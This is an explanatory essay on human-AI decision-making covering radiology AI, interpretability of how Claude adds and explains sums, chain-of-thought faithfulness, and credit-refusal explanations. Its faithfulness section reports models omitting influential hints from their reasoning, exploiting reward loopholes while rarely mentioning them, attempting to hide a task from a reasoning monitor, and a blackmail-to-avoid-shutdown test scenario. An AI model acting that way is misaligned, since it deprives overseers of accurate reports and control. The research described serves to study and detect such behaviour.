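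Doctors can rely too much on a program as well as too little. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the program wrongly gave some breast X-rays the all-clear. The median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. This fall alone doesn't prove that readers trusted the program too much overall, because anyone who gives a program any weight will do worse on cases chosen because it was wrong. It is more worrying that, according to the eye-tracking results, readers looked less at the cancers after a false all-clear, so the program had reduced the evidence they gathered for themselves.

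### Splitting the cases

If doctors combine the two judgements badly, a hospital could instead give each case to either the program or a doctor. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide the cases for airspace opacity, assuming that a doctor's reading costs $10 and the program's costs nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the program should decide almost every case alone. As that cost rises, doctors take on more cases, up to about half, and in most of these they do better without seeing the program's probability. Compared with sending every case to a doctor, the most accurate split would reduce errors and save $4.90 per case.

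The team calculated this from experimental data and did not try the split in a hospital. They also considered only one abnormality at a time. A real X-ray may be clear for one condition and uncertain for another, and the radiologist who checks the uncertain one has to look at the image anyway. Doctors might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the hard cases.

In a more direct test from outside medicine, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who checked facts with a program's help. The best policy let the program decide when it was confident and sent uncertain cases to people. Their method also accurately predicted the results of policies it had not been fitted to. They recommend showing people the program's prediction in the uncertain cases, but found that this added almost nothing once the program was deciding the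 cases it was confident about. Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave the program too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they distrusted the program.

In an editorial in the journal of the radiologists' society RSNA (2025), Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar have already argued that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles. Rajpurkar also co-authored the X-ray experiment, so the editorial does not independently confirm it.

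### Showing the program's answer later

A doctor who commits to a judgement before seeing the program's answer can't use that answer as a reason to skip her own examination. But she still has to combine the answer with her judgement afterwards. The 35 radiologists in the third X-ray design worked in this order, and the team reports broadly the same pattern of results in all three designs.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that compared the two orders more directly by secretly replacing some of a program's outputs with plausible errors. When radiologists saw the false advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after their own reading, they abandoned a correct first impression in 61 of 180 (33.9%). A difference of four cases could easily be chance, so this is no evidence that reading the X-ray first protects doctors from bad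 advice. Adding explanations reduced both rates.

### Letting a formula combine the two

The doctor could also state her own probability and let a formula combine it with the program's. Agarwal and colleagues tested this using estimates that radiologists had already made from the X-ray and the history, without the program. They fitted a standard statistical formula to the experts' verdicts, using these estimates and the program's probabilities. The combined estimates had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the program alone. Because the formula's weights are fitted to past cases, it can allow for the average overlap without anyone identifying which shadow both the doctor and the program had used.

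The gain is modest, and it might shrink in practice. A doctor who disagreed with the formula's results could learn to state 95% when she meant 70%. Agarwal and colleagues leave such tactics to future work.

### Training doctors

Before the experiment, the radiologists read about the program's accuracy, saw 50 example patients with its output, and answered questions to check their understanding. Only 16% of them later said they thought the program was inaccurate. But this training was evidently not enough to teach them how to use its probabilities, and the experiment did not test longer training with feedback.

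*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine when it is worth letting a doctor learn. In one example, three tests should have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in a diagnosis, but the doctor gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. If she uses all three, her average squared error is 0.5² + 0.05² = 0.2525. If the program withholds the first test, she loses its information but no longer gives it too much weight, and her error falls to 0.3² + 0.05² = 0.0925.

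For a single patient, withholding the first test is better. But if the doctor learns the right weight for any test after using it once, her error with all three tests falls to zero after the first patient, while her error without the first test stays at 0.09 for every later patient. By the third patient, her total error is lower if she has used all three tests.

The model assumes that the doctor eventually learns the true weights. A radiologist may never find out whether a faint opacity was what she thought, and without that feedback she can't learn how far to trust either the program or herself. She would also need to learn when the program's evidence overlaps with hers, and she can't learn that from an overall accuracy figure.

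### A shared causal model

*Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain, 2025) proposes that a person and an AI system build an explicit causal model that both can inspect and revise. In one example, a physics teacher has a student who draws correct diagrams but gives wrong explanations. An ordinary assistant prescribes more exercises, while the proposed system suggests that the vocabulary may be confusing the student, and the teacher tests this idea before she or the system changes the plan. Training would reward the system for good results and for keeping its causal model and aims close to the teacher's, though it should still challenge her when the evidence is against her.

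In radiology, such a model might address double counting. If a diagram showed that the doctor's suspicion and the program's score both came from the same shadow, she could see that she had one piece of evidence, not two. But the program would have to identify correctly what its score depends on, and researchers could do this only in part for the colon and retina networks. Jain presents the idea as a research agenda and reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that it would improve decisions.

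## How a language model says it adds, and how it adds

The last stage of a joint decision is giving reasons, which the law sometimes requires. A chat assistant will readily explain how it reached an answer if asked. Researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation of how it did one small sum with the computation behind its answer, and the two didn't match.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, works out 36 + 59. The model uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum, using a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to a feature for sums that end in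 5.

Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92, and no step in the trace carries a 1. The estimate can be rough, since any value between 90 and 100 would give the same answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the sum in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the new wording had not made the model switch to the school method.

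### How the tracing works

A language model's units are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation with 30 million features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the model's layers will compute from an activation instead of reconstructing the activation. For a given prompt, the team calculates how much each active feature raises or lowers later features. They drop the weak influences, group similar features by hand and label the groups. The resulting graph leads from the words of the prompt to the answer.

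The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on the original model by changing features while the model ran. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, the last digit of 9 + 9, as one would expect if the two paths were separate. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92.

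The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text without sums. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of the adding.

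Much of the computation remains unexplained. The imitation never matches the original model exactly, and the graph represents the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also copies the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on, without explaining them. The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The interventions show that the two paths affect the answer, but they don't rule out other paths, so something like a carry could exist in the unexplained part of 36 + 59.

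### Why the explanation is wrong

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to add and learns to explain addition through different processes. It learns to explain addition from texts in which people describe their methods, which usually involve carrying digits. It learns to add because training adjusts its parameters when it predicts a sum badly, so it can learn any method that predicts sums well. Neither process compares the explanation with the activations. Training on raters' comparisons would not do so either, because raters see only the text, and an explanation that describes carrying looks good to them.

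The model's explanation is a good justification of its answer, because carrying proves that 36 + 59 is 95 and a person can use it to check the sum. But the explanation doesn't help predict when the model will make mistakes. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so someone who believed the explanation would expect the model to add twenty-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones. The model actually uses rough estimates and memorised last digits, which give no reason to expect this.

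Some explanations do match the trace. In one example, the prompt described a pregnant woman with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, and its explanation was that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trace contained features for pre-eclampsia, although the prompt never used the word. When the team suppressed these features, the model instead chose loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

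In another example, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but the team could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two conditions. Both explanations read like sound medicine, so a doctor could not tell from the text which one had more support in the graph.

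### People who name the wrong cause

People also give plausible but wrong accounts of their own behaviour. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen it for qualities such as the knit, and almost all denied that position could have had any effect.

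Some of those denials may have been true. About 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the right, and 25% would have done so by chance, so position may explain as few as 15 of every 40 such choices. But all four pairs had the same knit, so the knit could not have been the reason for choosing one over the others.

In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon". When they were later asked to name a detergent, they were about twice as likely as others to say "Tide". They explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by applying a general theory of what causes it. Outsiders' guesses about what would influence someone in a given situation closely matched the reasons that people in that situation gave.

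The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is likewise what an outsider would guess, and doing the sum seems to have contributed nothing to that explanation.

The comparison with people fails for slow, deliberate steps. A person who adds 36 and 59 by carrying has to keep the 1 in mind, and can usually report this correctly. The shoppers also missed only one influence on a preference, while the model described a whole procedure that the trace does not contain. A language model can also draw on stored results from every earlier word in the conversation, whereas a shopper can't replay what happened in her brain a minute ago. Some of the information needed for a correct explanation may therefore still be available when the model writes one, even if it was never trained to use that information.

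### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

The model explained its sum after answering. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might give a more accurate account of how they reach the answer. Researchers test this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and an early Claude would mention a bias in the prompt when explaining their answers. They either rearranged the example questions so that the right answer was always option A, or had the user suggest an answer. These changes lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The team read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. In one case, a model correctly answered that a sentence about the footballer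 Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. When the answer to every example was A, it answered that the sentence was implausible, and its explanation was that the phrase belonged to another sport.

Those models had little training in written reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had much more, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the prompt's formatting. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. They then calculated how often it did, correcting for answers that would have changed by chance.

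Claude's actual rate was 25%, and R1's was 39%. When the hint said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 only 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. The team also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

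However, these hints were easy to use. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing out any steps, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two small numbers. Later in 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the test with hints that took several steps to work out. When a model needed written steps to use a hint, its reasoning almost always showed it using the hint. In a similar test, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked models to hide a second task from a monitor that read their reasoning. If the task was hard enough to need written steps, the models usually failed to hide it unless they had a lot of help, such as detailed instructions from people.

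Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. It is least informative about small influences, such as a user's opinion, that can change an answer in one step. As models improve, they can do more without writing anything, so they need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

### Representations that a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a way to find some of this unwritten reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns in a model's activations that make it more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what happens to the final layer when an earlier activation changes slightly:

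J = average of (change in final activation / small change in activation h)

word scores = W × J × h

W is the grid of numbers the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every word. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. J is an average over positions in 1,000 texts, so the lens picks out patterns that lead towards a word in general rather than in only one context.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 adds 3 to the score for "spider" in one text and 1 in another, so the average is 2. Raising the second by 1 adds 0.5 on average. Using these averages, the activation (1.5, 1) gives "spider" a score of 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. Scoring every word this way and ranking the results gives a readable list.

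When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" was high on the list, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. The team then swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unspoken step like this, a swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

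"J-space" is the team's name for the part of an activation that a few of these word patterns can rebuild. About 25 patterns are typically active at once, though many represent related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

In the concepts the team tested, the part of the representation inside the J-space held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. The team asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped one part of the item's representation for the same part of another item's. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the part outside the J-space, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

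While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. The intermediate results were therefore in a form the model could report. But the lens did not show how the model added 4 and 17, the kind of step Claude 3.5 Haiku described wrongly for 36 + 59. Swaps also worked poorly for number words in general. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens represents them badly.

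### What the model loses without it

To block the J-space, the team removed the ten strongest word patterns at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. But it still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before.

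School-level maths problems fell between these extremes. The model coped much better when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. The team thinks this is because the written steps hold what the J-space would otherwise have to hold. This supports the METR and DeepMind results, because it suggests that part of the computation depends on the written steps.

Information can also move into the J-space when a task requires it. To continue a passage with lines of fixed width, the model had to track how many characters each line contained, but the lens showed no numbers. When the model had to say how long the line was, numbers appeared. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where it broke its lines.

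The lens also gives a way to check written reasoning. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In 71% of 180 runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. After the team removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. So its written reasoning had often included something that affected its behaviour.

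In other cases, the model didn't mention what the lens showed. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results without comment, while the lens showed "fake" and "injection". Gurnee and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't provide a rate of omission to compare with Chen's.

### The neuroscientists' assessment

The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. It holds that the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious systems, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's main developers, call the J-space a landmark finding. They see close parallels between the J-space and the theory's workspace, since both have limited capacity, play a role in flexible reasoning and aren't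 needed for routine processing.

They also list differences between Claude and humans. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items, compared with 25 patterns in the J-space, though they think 25 overstates the number of separate ideas there. The brain keeps a thought active by sending signals round in loops, whereas a language model passes them through its layers once for each token. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Under the theory, being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, so they think Claude shows many of the ingredients of consciousness. Other researchers Anthropic invited to comment doubt that this kind of access is enough for experience.

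Dehaene and Naccache connect the J-space to the addition result. They note that people can mostly introspect only on slow, step-by-step thinking and invent explanations for much of the rest. In a 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The two neuroscientists suspect the J-space has a similar limit but say the evidence is still insufficient. The addition trace and the J-space study also used different models, so nobody has yet shown that the two paths to 95 lie outside the J-space.

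The finding has some independent support. In Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he replicated the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He considers the lens an imperfect approximation and expects it to miss important things and produce many false positives. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) acknowledges that the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

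### What a model can and cannot report

A great deal of processing affects a model's answers without being in a form the model can put into words. Asking for a more honest or more detailed explanation would not by itself change this, just as pressing the shoppers about position did not make them aware of its effect. The 10% figure is not the share of its processing that a model can report, however, because the lens misses some concepts and the character counts show that information outside the J-space can enter it on request.

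A person who works with an assistant can still use its reasons as claims to check. A doctor can check whether the symptoms fit pre-eclampsia, however the model arrived at that diagnosis. But the written reasoning is poor evidence of whether her own opinion influenced the answer. To test that, she could ask the same question in new conversations, with and without her opinion, and compare the answers. She would need to do this a few times each way, because answers can vary by chance.

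## A refused loan: turning a score into reasons

The law often requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan. A bank's program may reduce an application to one number, such as 30 out of 100, and a loan officer may refuse the loan because of it. The applicant needs to know whether the bank had her details right and what she could change before she applies again, and she can't learn either from the number alone. The bank can't safely rely on a language model for the reasons, since it can generate a fluent description of steps it never carried out.

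### The duty to explain in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, an American lender that rejects an application must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just tell her that her score was too low. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her, and the lender can name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against her.

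The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, twice applied these rules to algorithms. It took the view in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give accurate reasons. The CFPB (2023) then told lenders to tick reasons on its sample form only if they were the real ones. For example, if an algorithm rejected someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

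The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The circulars only interpreted the law, so their withdrawal didn't remove the duty to give specific reasons, but lenders no longer have the agency's guidance on how that duty applies to complex models.

### A phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, identified only as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had automatically assessed her credit standing as too low. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The firm told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score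 and other information that indicated very good credit, although its actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the decision. CK sued again, and a second court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. It also included scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

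In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to help people give their own view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell people the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

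Much of the expert's list was for checking the explanation, while the emphasis in the ruling is on making it understandable. Both matter in CK's case, because "equal weighting" is easy to understand but doesn't fit the result. If a firm claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). An authority could then check the details on the customer's behalf.

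### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal. The law firm Arthur Cox points to a 2023 ruling that limits this tactic. Under that ruling, producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The law is less clear if a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several.

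The EU's AI Act contains a second right that fits joint decisions better, because it doesn't require the system to have decided alone. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*) if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems, including judging creditworthiness. Draft EU guidelines also treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

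Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore argues that the article matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. An example might be a refusal by a loan officer who used a score but didn't rely strongly on it.

It is unclear whether an applicant can use this right yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the rules that classify a credit system as high-risk until 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An applicant could argue that Article 86 is already in force, and the bank could reply that no credit system legally counts as high-risk yet.

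### Dividing the blame for a low score

To give principal reasons, a bank has to work out how much each fact lowered the score. Many use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. The method starts from a baseline applicant and introduces the real applicant's facts one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. Because the result depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders:

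attribution of a fact = average over all orders of (score just after adding it − score just before).

Suppose two lenders' programs give the following scores, and both lenders accept applicants who score at least 42.

| Applicant | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, average debt (the baseline) | 50 | 50 |
| Low income, average debt | 46 | 41 |
| Average income, high debt | 44 | 39 |
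| Low income, high debt | 30 | 30 |

An applicant with a low income and high debt scores 30 with both. At lender A, if income comes first, it lowers the score by 4 (from 50 to 46), and debt then lowers it by 16. If debt comes first, it lowers the score by 6, and income then lowers it by 14. The averages are

income: (−4 − 14)/2 = −9

debt: (−6 − 16)/2 = −11.

The two attributions add up to −20, the full change from 50 to 30. This property is one of the method's attractions, and Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the change has it and also meets a few other reasonable conditions.

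At lender A, low income alone lowers the score by 4 points and high debt alone lowers it by 6, but having both lowers it by 20. The extra 10 points are the interaction. The method splits them equally between the two facts, so the attributions are −4 − 5 = −9 for low income and −6 − 5 = −11 for high debt, which don't show the interaction. At lender B, low income always lowers the score by 9 points and high debt always lowers it by 11, so there is no interaction, but the attributions are the same.

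The applicant would get the same explanation from both lenders but would need to do different things to get a loan from each. If her income rose to the average, lender A would score her at 44 and accept her, while lender B would score her at 39 and refuse her again. Paying down her debt to the average would also be enough at lender A (46) but not at lender B (41). The attributions divide up a past score, so she can't tell from them what would happen if she earned more.

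This problem extends beyond small examples. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently flexible models, Shapley values and some related methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how a model would respond to a change in its input. A bank can test this directly by running the program again with a higher income.

A real scoring program might use 20 facts, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to score, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. The software also has to choose a substitute for each fact it hasn't added yet. For someone with a low income, it could use the average debt of all applicants or of other low-income applicants. The second choice can assign part of the blame to a fact the scoring program never uses, because that fact is correlated with one it does use.

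### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with $5,000 more income you would have been accepted". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach for the GDPR in 2017. A computer searches for an altered application, x′, that is as close as possible to the real one, x, but gets the score the applicant needed. It does this by making the following quantity as small as possible:

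λ × (score of x′ − target score)² + distance between x and x′.

λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target rather than staying close to the real application. Suppose a third lender's score is income minus half of debt, both in thousands of dollars, and an applicant earns $47,000 and owes $20,000. She scores 47 − 10 = 37 and needs 42. The search measures distance by dividing each change by how much that figure typically varies between applicants, which is $10,000 for both income and debt. With λ at 1, the best solution is to raise her income by $4,950, which leaves her 0.05 points short. The computer therefore raises λ until the gap is negligible, and the suggested increase approaches $5,000.

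Many other changes would work. She could reduce her debt by $10,000, or earn $3,000 more and owe $4,000 less. The distances are 0.5 for the change in income, 1.0 for the change in debt and 0.7 for the combination, so the computer recommends more income. But if debts typically varied by $25,000, the debt change would have a distance of 0.4, and the computer would recommend that instead. The advice would change because other people's debts varied more, even though the applicant and the lender's rule stayed the same. Some programs avoid this by offering several options and letting her choose.

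A suggested change may also be impossible. Nobody can become younger, and a bankruptcy stays on someone's record for years. In 2019, Berk Ustun and colleagues described a method for simple scoring formulas that searches only changes a person could make and can prove when none would be enough. Other changes have side effects. If the lender also gives one point for each year in the current job, an applicant who leaves a job after six years for one that pays $5,000 more could end up a point lower. To predict this, the program would need a model of how a person's circumstances affect one another, as well as the scoring formula.

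An explanation can be useful even when it names a change the applicant can't make. If a woman learns that the bank would have accepted a man with the same income and debt, she can't use this to qualify for a loan, but she has strong grounds for a legal complaint. A bank that reports only practical changes would tell her to earn more and never mention this. The best counterfactual therefore depends on whether she wants to get a loan later or challenge the refusal.

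### Different methods, different reasons

Different attribution methods can give different reasons for refusing the same applicant. Regulation B's commentary allows lenders to select reasons from a scoring system in several ways. For example, a lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
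|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Debt | 12 | 18 | 20 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on income and 6 on debt, so income ranks first among the reasons. Compared with those who just passed, she is 4 short on income and 8 on debt, so debt ranks first. Both comparisons are accurate, and neither gives the one true reason for her refusal. With 20 factors and a notice that lists only four, the choice of comparison could decide whether her debt appears at all.

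In a 2022 study, Satyapriya Krishna, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found such disagreements when they applied six modern attribution methods to several prediction tasks, including one based on 1,000 German loan applicants. The methods often disagreed on which features mattered most, on their order, and even on whether a feature had raised or lowered the score. Most of the data scientists the researchers interviewed had encountered the problem in their own work. They had no principled way to resolve it, and some used the method they liked best.

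Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't by itself show that any of them is wrong, because they measure different things. One may fit a straight line to the scores of slightly altered applications, while another may use Shapley's method, which averages each feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be added. But the disagreement gives a lender a choice of reasons, and the lender may prefer the ones that look least discriminatory.

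A dishonest lender could hide its real criteria from the tools used to explain scores. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program for the German data that scored real applicants by sex. Popular explanation tools test a program on many artificially altered applications, which often look unlike real ones. The program learned to recognise these and scored them by a harmless feature, so the tools reported that feature as important and usually missed sex. An outside inspector could check for this by comparing the program's scores for real men and women with similar finances, but a single applicant can't.

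### Why people look for a story

Even an accurate list of attributions leaves out the causal narrative that people want from an explanation. People usually make sense of evidence by arranging it into such a narrative, which describes the sequence of causes that led to a result. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied this in the 1980s with mock jurors in a murder case. The jurors explained their verdicts by describing a chain of events with motives and causes, and they filled gaps with events that no witness had mentioned. Jurors who reached different verdicts had built different stories from the same evidence.

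In an experiment published in 1988, Pennington and Hastie tested whether the story affected the verdict. Everyone got the same evidence, but each side's case followed either the order of events or the order in which witnesses had testified.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% guilty | 78% guilty |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% guilty | 63% guilty |

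The side whose evidence was easier to turn into a story had a large advantage, even though its evidence was no stronger. A good story can therefore also make people too confident.

A loan officer who sees "low income" and "high debt" can easily imagine why the applicant would default. She might have lost her overtime, started paying rent with a credit card, and fallen behind on the interest. The program had no data on any of this, and the debt could equally be a student loan for a course that will soon double her pay. The attributions explain why the program gave her a low score, not why she would fail to repay, because a program can predict defaults from correlations without any information about what causes them.

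A short causal account can sometimes convey more than the numbers. An applicant at lender A who reads "Your income would have been enough if you had less debt" learns that her income and debt interact, which she couldn't learn from −9 and −11. The bank can check that sentence by running the program with her income and an average debt, but it can't check the story about the overtime this way.

### The same probability, a different verdict

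In 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells showed that people can accept a probability and still refuse to act on it. He described a lawsuit in which a bus had run over a woman's dog on a road used by only two bus companies. In one version, the evidence was that the defendant owned 80% of the buses. In another, a witness whose records were right 80% of the time had identified the bus as the defendant's. People put the probability that the defendant's bus had hit the dog at about 80% in both cases. But most found the company liable on the witness's evidence, while very few did on its share of the buses. Experienced judges responded much as students did.

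In one of Wells's tests, tyre marks from the scene matched 80% of the defendant's buses and 20% of the other company's. Most people still wouldn't hold the defendant liable, even though this evidence came from the accident itself. They became much more willing when an expert used the same tyre marks to conclude that the defendant's bus had hit the dog. Wells suggested that people want evidence that would be wrong if the defendant were innocent. If the other company's bus had hit the dog, the expert's conclusion would be false, but the figures about tyres and traffic would still be correct.

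This reluctance can be rational even though the chance of a wrong verdict is the same. A court that relied on traffic figures would make the larger company pay for every accident without a witness, including the 20% its rival had caused. The rival would never pay, so it would have less reason to drive carefully.

An applicant may object to a credit score for a similar reason. Suppose 20 in every 100 people who score 30 would fail to repay. If the bank refuses all of them, it turns away 80 who would have repaid, and the statistic applies equally to all 100. Unlike in a trial, the event hasn't happened yet, so no witness can report whether the applicant will repay, and the bank has to rely on some kind of statistical pattern. It can still choose facts that she has some control over, such as her own record of missed payments, rather than the average for her neighbourhood. Wells's results suggest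 that this wouldn't satisfy everyone. They also suggest that colleagues may give too much weight to a loan officer's statement that he "believes" the applicant will default.

### Rules that nobody can read and rules that make no sense

In a 2018 article on explainable machines, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas separated two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if a person who can inspect all of it still can't work out how it reaches its results, as is usually the case with neural networks. It is nonintuitive if the person can follow the rule but can't see why it should predict anything. For example, the retailer Canadian Tire reportedly found in 2002 that credit card customers who bought felt pads to protect their floors from chair legs rarely missed a payment. A rule that rates these customers as lower risk is easy to follow, but buying felt pads seems an odd reason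 to grant someone credit.

Attributions and counterfactuals help with the first complaint only. A counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan if you had bought felt pads" could be accurate, and the applicant would still reasonably find it absurd. American law accepts such reasons. Regulation B's commentary requires a lender to disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with creditworthiness isn't clear to her.

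Here too, people tend to supply a story: careful people protect their floors and also pay their bills, so felt pads start to seem like a sensible thing to consider. The story may be true, but the pads might also indicate that someone owns a house with wooden floors and so has money. Selbst and Barocas warn against judging a rule by intuition alone, because a plausible story can make an unfair rule look acceptable, and a surprising rule can be a useful discovery. They recommend that companies also document how they built a model, including what they chose to predict and which data they used. The record could show whether the company had tested other explanations of the felt pads, which no analysis of a single refusal would reveal.

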